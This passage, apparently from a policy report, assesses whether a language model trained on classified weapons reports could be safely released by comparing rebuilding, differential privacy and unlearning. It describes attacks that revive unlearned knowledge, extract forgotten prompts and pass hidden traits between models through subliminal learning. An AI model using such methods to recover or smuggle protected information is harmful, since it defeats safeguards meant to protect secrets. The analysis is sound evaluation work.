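The method discards some of the old weights, with the amount set by α, and adds random noise N, with its strength set by β. Distillation then repairs the damage. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as a model retrained on filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power. The team also tested it on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, using a two-billion-parameter model and much less training. In that test, it was no better overall than some rival methods and lowered the general exam score by about five points.

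In the worked example, 60–80% of the compute for retraining would be at least 300,000 chip-hours, which makes little sense when producing a clean starting point takes 17 chip-hours. The laboratory might be more tempted to apply unlearning to the classified model, then train the company's original model, as the student, to imitate it. The student would never be trained on a weapons report but might pick up the classified model's better coding and knowledge of aging metals.

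Research on subliminal learning suggests that this is risky. In the original experiments, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, as they would here. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) showed that subliminal learning can also pass on a new skill.

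The researchers created a small random network that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher model on 50,000 examples to predict its outputs. The teacher reached an R², the share of the variation explained, of 0.92. It then wrote lists of words and answers to ordinary questions, and the researchers removed every digit and every word related to the task. A student model trained on this text reached an R² of 0.38. The best linear formula fitted to the real examples reached 0.27, so the student had learned some of the network's nonlinear behavior.

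The student learned this only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which is also how Lee and colleagues distilled their models. When it trained on the teacher's words alone, its R² was zero. But training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, using only the words, improved a skill the student already had, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%.

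The random network is uncomfortably similar to a classified material property, which might also be a function of a few measurements that nobody could guess. A student model that had learned a rough version of that property might count as revealing it. However, Dubiński and colleagues did not try to make the teacher unlearn the skill before distillation, and they did not test whether a particular sentence or figure can pass from teacher to student this way.

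Starting with fresh weights helps, but may not be enough. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether small student models picked up their teachers' preferences for animals, and varied what the students and teachers had in common. When student and teacher began as the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any untreated control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point. Some transfer occurred even between models with different architectures. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the transfer to LoRA adapters, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights.

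### Leaks that a clean list of documents would miss

The definition of exact unlearning takes the remaining data and the training procedure as given, so secrets can return through either of them.

Synthetic data is the most obvious way classified information could reach the new model. The laboratory might ask its classified model to write practice problems for the new one, and a DOE reviewer might read every page without finding a secret. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers found that hidden traits can survive faithful paraphrasing, and filtering text by its meaning may not be enough. It would be safer to treat anything the classified model wrote or edited as part of the forget set.

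Secrets could also pass through a reward signal if the classified model graded the new model's answers. Tang and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each token. The preference still passed to the student, and a few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A pass-or-fail grade carries much less information than full probabilities. Each grade carries at most one bit, so 100,000 grades could convey at most 100,000 bits, or roughly four pages of text. The real amount would almost certainly be far smaller, but using a grader that had never seen the reports would avoid the problem.

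The people who build the new model may know secrets that influence their choices. Suppose engineers train 64 candidate models without any classified input, then pick the one that does best on a classified test. Their choice can reveal at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits about the secrets, which is negligible unless they repeat the process many times. A blocklist could reveal more. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model compile theirs from documents on the subject they wanted to exclude. If the laboratory did the same with weapons reports, someone might infer which terms were sensitive from the gaps in the new model's knowledge. A filter based on broad, publicly known topics would reveal less.

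### Whether the result is worth having

A rebuilt model might be free of classified information, but the model that the laboratory asked to release would stay classified. The partners would receive a substitute that lacked anything the original could have learned only from the weapons reports. Rebuilding therefore avoids the question of whether DOE can declassify the original weights.

Supporters can reply that the partners could never have received the classified part of the improvement anyway. The partners can lawfully have better coding and unclassified facts about metals, and the laboratory can teach a new model both from cleared documents while keeping the full model for staff with clearances. With adapters or gradient routing, the same training effort produces both versions.

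The reply is less convincing where the useful facts appear only in classified reports, because someone would have to review those reports and extract the unclassified passages. In the example, the classified half of the collection has 500 million tokens, or about 750,000 pages. One person reviewing 100 pages a day would need more than thirty years. The laboratory could start with the reports on aging metals, which might be a small fraction of the total, but reviewing them would still cost far more than the 17 chip-hours of training.

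Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. For example, if accurately predicting how a metal ages depends on a classified measurement, a model rebuilt without that measurement will predict the aging less accurately.

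## The case for a mathematical limit on disclosure

Rebuilding the model means either giving up whatever appears only in the classified reports or paying people to read them. Differential privacy would let the laboratory train on the reports themselves, using a method that limits how much any one record can change the weights. The limit follows from a proof about the training procedure, so it doesn't depend on testing the finished model. It holds against every attack on the weights, including attacks invented long after the release. None of the unlearning methods that work on large models comes with such a proof.

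### What the guarantee promises

A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set R of possible weights,

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

Suppose one record contains a secret three-digit number, and a particular attack tries to recover that number from the model's weights. If the model had been trained without the record, the attack could only guess, and would succeed one time in a thousand. With the record, its chance of success is at most e^ε times as high, plus δ. e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 7.4 when ε is 2. At ε = 2, the chance of success is at most about 0.74%, plus δ.

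The δ allows for rare outcomes in which the multiplier doesn't hold. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published a whole record with probability δ and otherwise ignored it would satisfy the definition.

The proof covers future attacks because any attack works on some set of weights R, and the inequality holds for every such set. Time alone does not weaken the limit, but further releases do. The ε values of separate analyses of the same data add up, as Near and Darais (2023) explain in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the laboratory trained a new model on the same reports every year with ε = 2, and released each model, the total would reach 20 after ten years.

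Near and Darais also explain that differential privacy does not prevent inferences about a person that don't depend on his record. If sales data show that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes, anyone can infer that a particular Joe probably does, even if his purchases are not in the data. By the same reasoning, differential privacy allows a model to learn a weapons fact in one report if enough other reports contain it too.

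### How private training works

The usual method is a modified form of gradient descent. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, set out the steps:

1. Choose a random batch, giving each record the same small chance q of joining it.
2. Calculate the gradient g of each record's error separately, and shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed length C. This is called clipping: clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
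3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
4. Divide by the batch size B, update the weights and repeat.

With step size η, each update is

θ ← θ − (η/B) × (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

Suppose C is 1. A routine page whose gradient has length 0.4 goes into the sum unchanged. A page with a surprising measurement might have a gradient of length 25, which clipping shortens to 1. No page can then move the sum by more than 1, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

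Each step still leaks a little, so the laboratory has to calculate the total. Adding up ε over 100,000 steps would give a number too large to be useful. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) describes a better method, which tracks the privacy loss ln(P(x)/Q(x)). Here x is the noisy result of a step, and P and Q are its probability densities with and without the record. Software combines the distributions of this loss over all the steps and converts the result into ε and δ. The total stays manageable partly because any given record is absent from most batches.

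The proof applies only if the laboratory follows the procedure exactly. Near and Darais compare the procedure to cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing software libraries. Engineers also usually try several learning rates on the same data and keep the best, which leaks a little more information. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers and practitioners commonly ignore this additional leakage, but DOE would have reason to count it.

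### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025, appears to be the largest language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When the researchers gave the model the openings of about a million training passages, it did not reproduce the continuation of any of them, even approximately. The earlier Gemma models all reproduced some.

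The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, about a page and a half of text. Sinha and colleagues packed their documents into sequences of this length, so a long document takes up several. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence.

VaultGemma is much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B and 6% for the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked the statements against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements were accurate, compared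 with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was trained before the Wikipedia articles existed.

No larger privately pretrained model appears to have come out since then, and Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page still described the same one-billion-parameter model in July 2026. In a 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, the Google team turned to private fine-tuning of custom models. This would suit the laboratory better than private pretraining. The company's original model was not trained on the weapons reports, so only the fine-tuning needs the guarantee, and the model would keep its general abilities.

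### When a secret appears in many records

A guarantee for one sequence is weak protection for a fact that recurs in many. To see how quickly it weakens, remove the k sequences that contain the secret one at a time. Each removal multiplies the limit by e^ε again and adds another δ, which the later multiplications enlarge. For all k sequences,

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ

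The table uses VaultGemma's ε and δ, with the three-digit number as the secret.

| Sequences containing the secret | Multiplier | Added term | Limit on the chance of recovering the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0000000001 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.000000002 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.00000002 | 40% |
| 4 | 2,981 | 0.0000002 | Over 99.9% |
| 11 | 3.6 billion | 0.59 | Over 99.9% |
| 12 | 26 billion | 4.7 | None |

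The added term exceeds 1 at twelve sequences. No probability can exceed 1, so the inequality then holds for any training procedure, even one that publishes the reports. In slightly different versions of the formula, this happens at eleven or thirteen sequences. For a three-digit secret, the limit is already useless at four. A single twenty-page report would fill about thirteen sequences.

However, this does not prove that a secret in twelve sequences would leak. The formula uses only ε and δ, so it has to allow for the worst procedure that satisfies them. Ganesh showed that calculating the limit for a group of records directly from the noise and the sampling rate gives a tighter result. In *Hush!*, Ganesh and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average privacy loss. If p is the chance of guessing a secret without the records, and r is the chance of recovering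 it from the weights, then

r × ln(r/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

For k sequences and T training steps, the KL divergence is at most roughly

T × k² × q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)

VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614, and each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of joining a given batch. These settings give a divergence of at most 0.0022k², where k is the number of sequences containing the three-digit number. The limit on the chance of recovering that number is about 9% if it appears in twelve sequences, but above 80% if it appears in fifty. Engineers could easily have copied an important figure into fifty reports.

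Tests on repeated text also suggest that VaultGemma memorized some of it. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi selected about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

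These results don't contradict Google's guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not check how often it contained each passage. Gemma 2 2B is also about twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorize more, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. Still, DOE would have to worry about repeated passages, and a test on those found plenty of memorization even though a test on random passages found none.

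### Protecting documents, programs or facts instead

The laboratory could define a record as something larger than a sequence. If a record is a whole report, the laboratory clips that report's combined gradient, so the report's length no longer matters. If a record is everything from one weapons program, the guarantee also covers facts that recur throughout the program's reports.

Larger records mean fewer records to train on. Private training works best with very large batches, because the noise in each step is then small compared with the sum of the gradients. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. The laboratory's entire classified collection of half a billion tokens would make only about 490,000 sequences, which is less than one such batch. If the reports came from twenty weapons programs and each program were a record, there would be only twenty gradients to offset the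 noise.

Protecting each fact would come closest to what DOE needs, but the model could not usefully learn a fact that can hardly affect it. Suppose ε is 1 for all the records that contain a certain three-digit measurement. The model's chance of giving the right answer can rise from 0.1% to at most about 0.27%, so it will be wrong at least 99.7% of the time. This limit follows from the definition, so no algorithm can avoid it.

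That is the right outcome for a classified fact. Private training is attractive because the model might still learn unclassified knowledge that is spread over thousands of pages, such as good coding practice, without anyone reviewing 750,000 pages first. But private training separates knowledge by how common it is, while DOE needs to separate it by whether it is classified. If a secret design principle recurs in hundreds of reports and a harmless measurement of an aging metal appears in only one, the model would be more likely to learn the secret.

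*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) makes the same objection about private life and journalism. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records, for over a year before publishing, and their messages were still sensitive despite being frequent. The paper calls "secret-level" privacy the ideal, but notes that it requires knowing where each secret begins and ends, which differential privacy was meant to avoid.

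Experiments by Ramesh and colleagues show how much useful knowledge private fine-tuning can lose. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for its original training. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its statements on those topics were accurate. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The difference from ordinary fine-tuning was statistically significant at ε = 8 but not at ε = 16. Knowledge from the original training survived, which is encouraging for the laboratory.

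In a second experiment, they taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each pass. The experiment used a small model and only five facts at each frequency, so the exact threshold would not carry over to the laboratory's model. But the result shows that private training can keep a model from learning a fact even when the fact is repeated far too often for the formula for groups to guarantee it.

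### Limits for listed secrets

*Hush!* offers a compromise for an organization that owns both the model and the data. The trainer lists the secrets and marks which examples contain each one. For every secret, the trainer sets p, the chance that an outsider could guess it without the model, and r, the highest acceptable chance of recovering it from the model. The trainer does not have to hide that the secrets exist, and can set a looser limit for less sensitive ones.

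To test this, Ganesh and colleagues fine-tuned a very small language model on scientific abstracts and treated 100,000 uncommon words as secrets. Each word appeared in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. They set p at one in ten billion and r between 0.02% and 0.1%. Their method samples some abstracts less often, or drops them, so that no secret appears too frequently. It needed about an eighth as much noise as training on all the abstracts, and lowered the error by about 7.5%. They calculated the privacy as if the data and batches were ten times larger, so a collection of the size they actually used would have needed more noise.

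DOE can list its secrets more easily than most organizations because its classification guides already do so. Finding every passage that contains them is harder, and Ganesh and colleagues call this kind of labeling "perhaps the most challenging part" of their approach. A laboratory with perfect labels could rebuild the model without the secret passages. The method would be most useful where deleting a passage would remove knowledge worth keeping along with the secret.

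*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) proposes a related guarantee, which limits how much a model trained on a secret can differ from one trained with a blank mask in its place. The paper warns that when secrets are correlated, knowing one may reveal another. Weapons data contain many such correlations, since measurements of the same device must agree with each other.

### NIST's guidelines

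Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the NIST guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025 to help organizations judge claims about differential privacy. The 2023 draft arranges the relevant factors in a pyramid, with each level depending on those below it. The value of ε and the unit of protection are at the top. Below them are the correctness of the algorithm and the security of the system, then questions such as who can be trusted with the data. A breach that exposes the original data makes the guarantee worthless, however small ε is.

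According to the draft, ε ≤ 1 is a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown the higher ones do not always protect people meaningfully. Two guarantees with the same ε may also differ greatly in strength if their units or δ values differ. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is slightly above the conservative range, and its guarantee covers only a page and a half of text.

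DOE could use the guidelines as a checklist, but not as a certification standard. NIST describes the draft as a first step toward standards and certification, and the series it belongs to covers information "other than national security-related". Co-author Gary Howarth said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness. The guidelines also concern harm to individuals, who usually contribute one record each, whereas a weapons secret has no natural unit comparable to a person's record.

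### Could DOE accept a probability?

Read literally, Part 1045's "contains or reveals" test seems to rule out any guarantee with ε above zero. If ε and δ were both zero, the weights would be independent of every report, so training on the reports would have been pointless.

But a more reasonable test of whether a file "reveals" a secret is whether having the file improves a person's chances of getting the secret right. A correct answer alone isn't enough, because someone who picks three digits at random will match a secret three-digit number one time in a thousand, and no official would classify a table of random digits for that reason. Differential privacy limits the improvement, so DOE could plausibly decide that a file does not reveal a secret if r is barely higher than p. It would be harder to argue that the file doesn't contain the secret, since private training lets a trace of every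 record into the weights. Officials also might not tolerate even a tiny increase.

To be useful to DOE, a limit would have to apply to each classified fact in the guides, across every report that contains it. It would also have to cover approximate answers, because a rough value can help a weapons designer. If a secret appears in twelve sequences, the chance of placing a number in the correct tenth of its range could rise from 10% to about 40% under VaultGemma's settings, according to the KL calculation. For some quantities, that would be a serious leak.

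As with exact unlearning, DOE could not confirm the limit from the weights alone. Its reviewers would need to inspect the training code, the source of the random noise and the records of every run, including discarded ones. They could do this on the classified network, and the work would be more like an ordinary technical audit than a search for secrets through billions of weights.

Private training may be more valuable for protecting a rebuilt model in case someone misfiles a classified report among the cleared ones. If the laboratory trained privately on the cleared documents, with each document as one record and ε = 1, an attacker would have at most about a 0.27% chance of recovering a three-digit secret that appeared only in the misfiled report. The guarantee is strong here because the mistake involves only one record. However, private training would make the model less capable.

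## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone or only suppressed

Unlearning is the only one of the four approaches that would let the laboratory release the weights it already has. Its supporters and critics disagree about whether it removes the weapons knowledge or only suppresses it. Researchers may not be able to tell which has happened by ordinary questioning, so they retrain unlearned models and see what knowledge returns.

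### Testing with facts that the retraining left out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning removes the date, nobody can tell from the finished weights which of the two the model once knew. In symbols,

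I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the amount that one reveals about the other. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test it indirectly. They take unrelated facts that a model has supposedly forgotten, retrain it on some of them and ask it about the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone work out the year of another, so if the model gets better at the facts it wasn't retrained on, the information must still have been in its weights.

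The test used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The facts included the years of 20th-century events and a version of the WMDP questions without overlaps. In each run, the unlearned model was retrained on 628 facts, in up to six passes, and tested on 157 others. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

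The result was different for a set of random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still failed, but after the other two methods, the retrained model answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so these methods had left little to recover. This is encouraging for the laboratory, which also added its weapons knowledge by fine-tuning. But Deeb and Roger tried only one such dataset, and random birthdays are unrelated, whereas the facts in weapons reports often support one another.

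A model can pass this test and still contain the facts. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. To see how well the test detects hidden knowledge, they taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to still be there. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

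### Reviving knowledge with harmless text

The retraining text does not have to contain any of the forgotten facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had a GPT model write general background paragraphs from public articles related to 15 WMDP questions, and checked that the paragraphs did not answer any test questions. They then retrained unlearned models on this text and asked them 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after retraining, close to the grade before unlearning.

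Hu and colleagues, who call this benign relearning, used lists of first names to show how it might work. They trained Llama 2 on lists in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, and applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times, it came back in 8% of attempts after 7 training steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When it had appeared only once, it never came back. By this logic, a figure that engineers copied from report to report beside the same part name would be much easier to revive than one that appears once.

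In the 2024 results, recovery became harder as unlearning went further, and against RMU the attack restored multiple-choice answers but not written ones. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, from February 2026, disputes part of the explanation. It finds that a shared topic plays a limited role and that similar sentence structure matters more. That may be worse for the laboratory, because technical reports tend to follow fixed formats, and the many older ones DOE has declassified could serve as retraining text even if they cover other subjects.

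### Suppressors

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models to find out why the knowledge returns. They measured the influence of each neuron, meaning a single number in the model's internal activations, on a forgotten answer:

A = h × ∂P(y|x)/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation and P(y|x) is the probability of answer y to question x. The neuron makes the answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. Real removal would shrink the positive influences, but Yang and colleagues found that common unlearning methods mostly left these in place and strengthened the negative ones. In effect, the methods created suppressors that outweighed the original knowledge, and the answer reappears when further training disturbs them.

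They tested this on Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, which answered 92% of three-choice questions about celebrities correctly. After unlearning, they kept only the questions the model now got wrong, so every method started at 0%. Retraining on a tenth of these questions raised accuracy on the others to 68% for gradient ascent and 53% for RMU, but only 18% for the older method NPO and 15% for SSIUU, their own method, which penalizes any growth in negative influence. Guessing among three options would score 33%, so neither NPO nor SSIUU showed any sign of recovery.

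Yang and colleagues also tested unlearning on TOFU, the benchmark of facts about invented authors, which the model learns by fine-tuning. They measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct wording. RMU lowered the match from 90% to 14%, but retraining on a tenth of the forget set, about four question-and-answer pairs, raised it back to 88%. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuned knowledge is always easy to remove. SSIUU resisted retraining better, but the match still rose from 18% to 32%.

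Suppressing a secret can reveal it, even without retraining. Yang and colleagues compared the right answer with a random wrong one in the middle and later layers of a model. After ordinary unlearning, the right answer was the more likely of the two only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for a model without the knowledge. An attacker who noticed the pattern could choose whichever answer the model rated less likely.

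Some unlearning methods train a model to decline questions about the forgotten subject, and these refusals leave a similar trace. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) identified the forgotten subjects with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, using only the retained data and the model's answers. The list of subjects a weapons laboratory had a model unlearn might itself be classified.

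### The defenses of 2026

If suppressors are the problem, one remedy is to stop them from forming. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called FDCU. It identifies the weights that currently make the hazardous answer more likely and largely freezes the others, so that unlearning has to weaken the knowledge itself. The minor-components method of Xiao and colleagues instead changes the weights along directions that further training is slow to reverse.

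Both groups also tested CIR, an earlier defense that removes from each update whatever is common to many different texts. The table shows accuracy on four-choice WMDP cybersecurity questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Model and retraining | Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 3 passes through 20% of the forget set | Gradient ascent | 35.4% | 59.6% |
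| Same | CIR | 27.9% | 27.1% |
| Same | FDCU | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 passes through 80% of the forget set | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Same | CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Same | CIR with minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Same | CIR with sharpness-aware minimization | 26.2% | 28.5% |

CIR appears to remove the knowledge completely under the lighter attack, but under the heavier one its score rises by 17 points. About five of those points only bring it back to the level of guessing. The two experiments also used different models and retrained different parts of them, so the number of passes may not explain the whole difference. Still, FDCU's perfect-looking result comes from the lighter attack, so it doesn't show how the method would do under the heavier one.

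The minor-components method held up well in other tests. The model's score on biology questions rose from 22.8% to 26.4%, compared with 64% before unlearning. Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the original model and retrains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's internal activations. The cybersecurity score rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%, while a model treated with gradient ascent recovered completely. But they had only 203 cybersecurity questions, so each test covered about 40.

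A model can appear to resist relearning simply because it can no longer learn anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest attack on Llama 3.1 8B restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU. Several other models recovered little, but their general behavior had already collapsed.

### How fast a model should learn what it never knew

The best results in the table end a few points above guessing. That gap could be a trace of the old knowledge, or it could be ordinary learning, since training on some questions can make a model slightly better at others. Deeb and Roger's model that had never seen the birthdays still reached 31.2%, about the same as the minor-components method on cybersecurity. To tell which it is, researchers would have to put a comparison model, trained the same way but without the forgotten data, through the same retraining.

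With a comparison model, a tester can also retrain on the forgotten facts themselves and measure the speed of learning. Suppose a ferry company has applied two unlearning methods to a model that knew the departure times of several hundred ferries. It then teaches the timetable to both unlearned models and to a comparison model, and tests them with four-choice questions. These invented scores follow the curve

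score = 25 + 70 × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where t is the number of training steps and τ sets the pace. The value of τ is 200 for the comparison model, 190 for Model A and 20 for Model B.

| Training steps | Comparison model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 32% | 32% | 69% |
| 100 | 53% | 54% | 95% |
| 600 | 92% | 92% | 95% |

All three models start at the level of guessing and end up learning the timetable, so the first and last rows don't distinguish them. The comparison model needs about 206 steps to reach 70%. Model A needs 196, as expected if the timetable had been removed from its weights. Model B needs only 21, because most of the timetable was still in its weights.

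If the model learns much more slowly than the comparison model, that is not evidence of removal either. The model may have collapsed, or its owner may have used a method that obstructs fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and after trying many training settings, they matched the results of fine-tuning the original model. The ferry company should therefore also teach all three models an unrelated timetable, which they ought to learn at the same pace.

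Few studies of language models include this control. The Wikipedia experiment with removable biology weights included it, and a model treated with RMU caught up seven times as fast as one that had never trained on biology. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained Llama 2 models on the TOFU facts they had forgotten. Its new method slowed relearning more than older methods did, but the model still relearned the facts faster than one that had never learned them, so by this standard some of the knowledge remained.

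*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most favorable result for unlearning. Its method adjusts each weight matrix as a whole rather than each number separately. The researchers unlearned a tenth of the TOFU facts, then retrained on a tenth of those, or about 40 question-and-answer pairs. Throughout the retraining, they measured how easily the model could complete a forgotten answer from its opening. With NPO and the new update, the model stayed close to one that had never learned the facts. This result would be expected if the facts were gone, but the TOFU experiments used models with at most three billion parameters, and retraining on 40 pairs is a very light attack.

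A comparison model can also show that recovery is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, studied image classifiers that had forgotten a category of image. They fed random numbers into the final layer, relabeled the cases where the classifier was least confident as the missing category, and retrained that layer. This often restored the category without using any images. But a classifier that has never seen a category may also learn it easily, so they subtracted the score of a model retrained without the category. Only some of the unlearning methods then did worse than the retrained model.

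To test its unlearned model properly, the laboratory has to train a control model without the classified reports. If the control is clean enough to serve as the standard, the laboratory could ask DOE to release it instead. The unlearned model is worth the extra effort only if it has kept useful knowledge that the control lacks. That knowledge would have come from the classified reports, so DOE would have to check it too.

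### What a training budget means when the attacker is a state

Supporters of unlearning can argue that no safeguard is absolute and that withstanding a stated amount of retraining is a reasonable standard. Safes have similar ratings, based on how long they resist a burglar with particular tools. Supporters can also argue that an attacker with enough data to restore the knowledge does not need the model.

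The argument about data is correct for some attacks. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and a recent competing one both became less effective after one pass of retraining on the forget set, which in the laboratory's case would be the weapons reports. But Deeb and Roger recovered facts that were not in their retraining data, and Hu and colleagues needed only public background information. A foreign government with a partial collection of weapons documents would resemble Deeb and Roger's attacker, who knows some of the facts and wants the rest.

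These experiments also used very little compute. In the heavier attack in the table, Xiao and colleagues went through about 160 questions 100 times. If a question takes 100 tokens, that is 1.6 million tokens, or about three minutes on one chip performing 400 trillion operations a second. By their formula, restoring a direction with a hundredth of the variance would take about five and a half hours, and one with a ten-thousandth about three weeks. A government could easily run that much computation, and if the weights were public, it could try again whenever somebody published a better method.

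More computing power does not help indefinitely, though. A model that goes through the same few questions thousands of times mostly memorizes those questions, and in one of Hu and colleagues' experiments the attack became less successful after 40 steps. Data is probably the tighter limit. Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that even unlimited retraining on related facts could not restore the minor directions, because these hold details peculiar to each fact. They estimate the ratio of useful signal to noise in a training step as

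√(Bρ / (1 − ρ))

where B is the number of examples in the step and ρ is the share of the variation along a direction that related texts have in common. If ρ is exactly zero, no amount of related text helps. If it is 0.001, a step with 1,000 examples already has as much signal as noise. The argument therefore depends on ρ being zero and not merely small, and they have not shown that it is. It also covers only attacks that work by retraining.

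Requiring unlearning to withstand attacks up to a set budget makes sense when that budget exceeds what the information is worth to the attacker. DOE could set such a budget for measurements of an aging metal, because a rival could repeat them at a known cost, but it could hardly set one for a weapon design. A test lasting a few minutes on one chip provides almost no evidence about what a state would achieve over decades.

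### What would settle the disagreement

A successful attack can show that a particular unlearning method only suppressed knowledge. If retraining on some facts brings back others that were left out, and a comparison model does not learn those others under the same treatment, then the information was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger's experiment with birthdays showed this for RMU. Removal is harder to show, since an attack may fail only because it was too weak.

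A proof that I(U(θ); Y) is zero, or close enough to zero, would settle the question in favor of unlearning, but no such proof exists for any method that works on large language models. The next best evidence would be an experiment based on the same definition. Before training its model, the laboratory could add invented facts to the reports, each with two possible answers, and pick each answer by coin toss. After unlearning, it would give several independent teams the weights, the answers to half of the invented facts, and as much time and computing power as they wanted, and ask them to find the other answers.

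Teams that learned nothing from the weights would get about 50% right. With 500 hidden answers, chance alone would put a team's score between 45.6% and 54.4% in 19 out of 20 cases, so a higher score would suggest that some knowledge had survived. With 100,000 hidden answers, the range narrows to between 49.7% and 50.3%, so the test could detect a much smaller leak. The laboratory would have to repeat some of the invented facts across many reports and connect others to each other, since the real secrets are unlikely to be as isolated as random birthdays. It would also need to test a model as large as the one it wants to release. If determined teams still did no better than chance, critics would have to explain how the knowledge could remain in the weights undetected.

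## Telling residual secrets from what public sources allow

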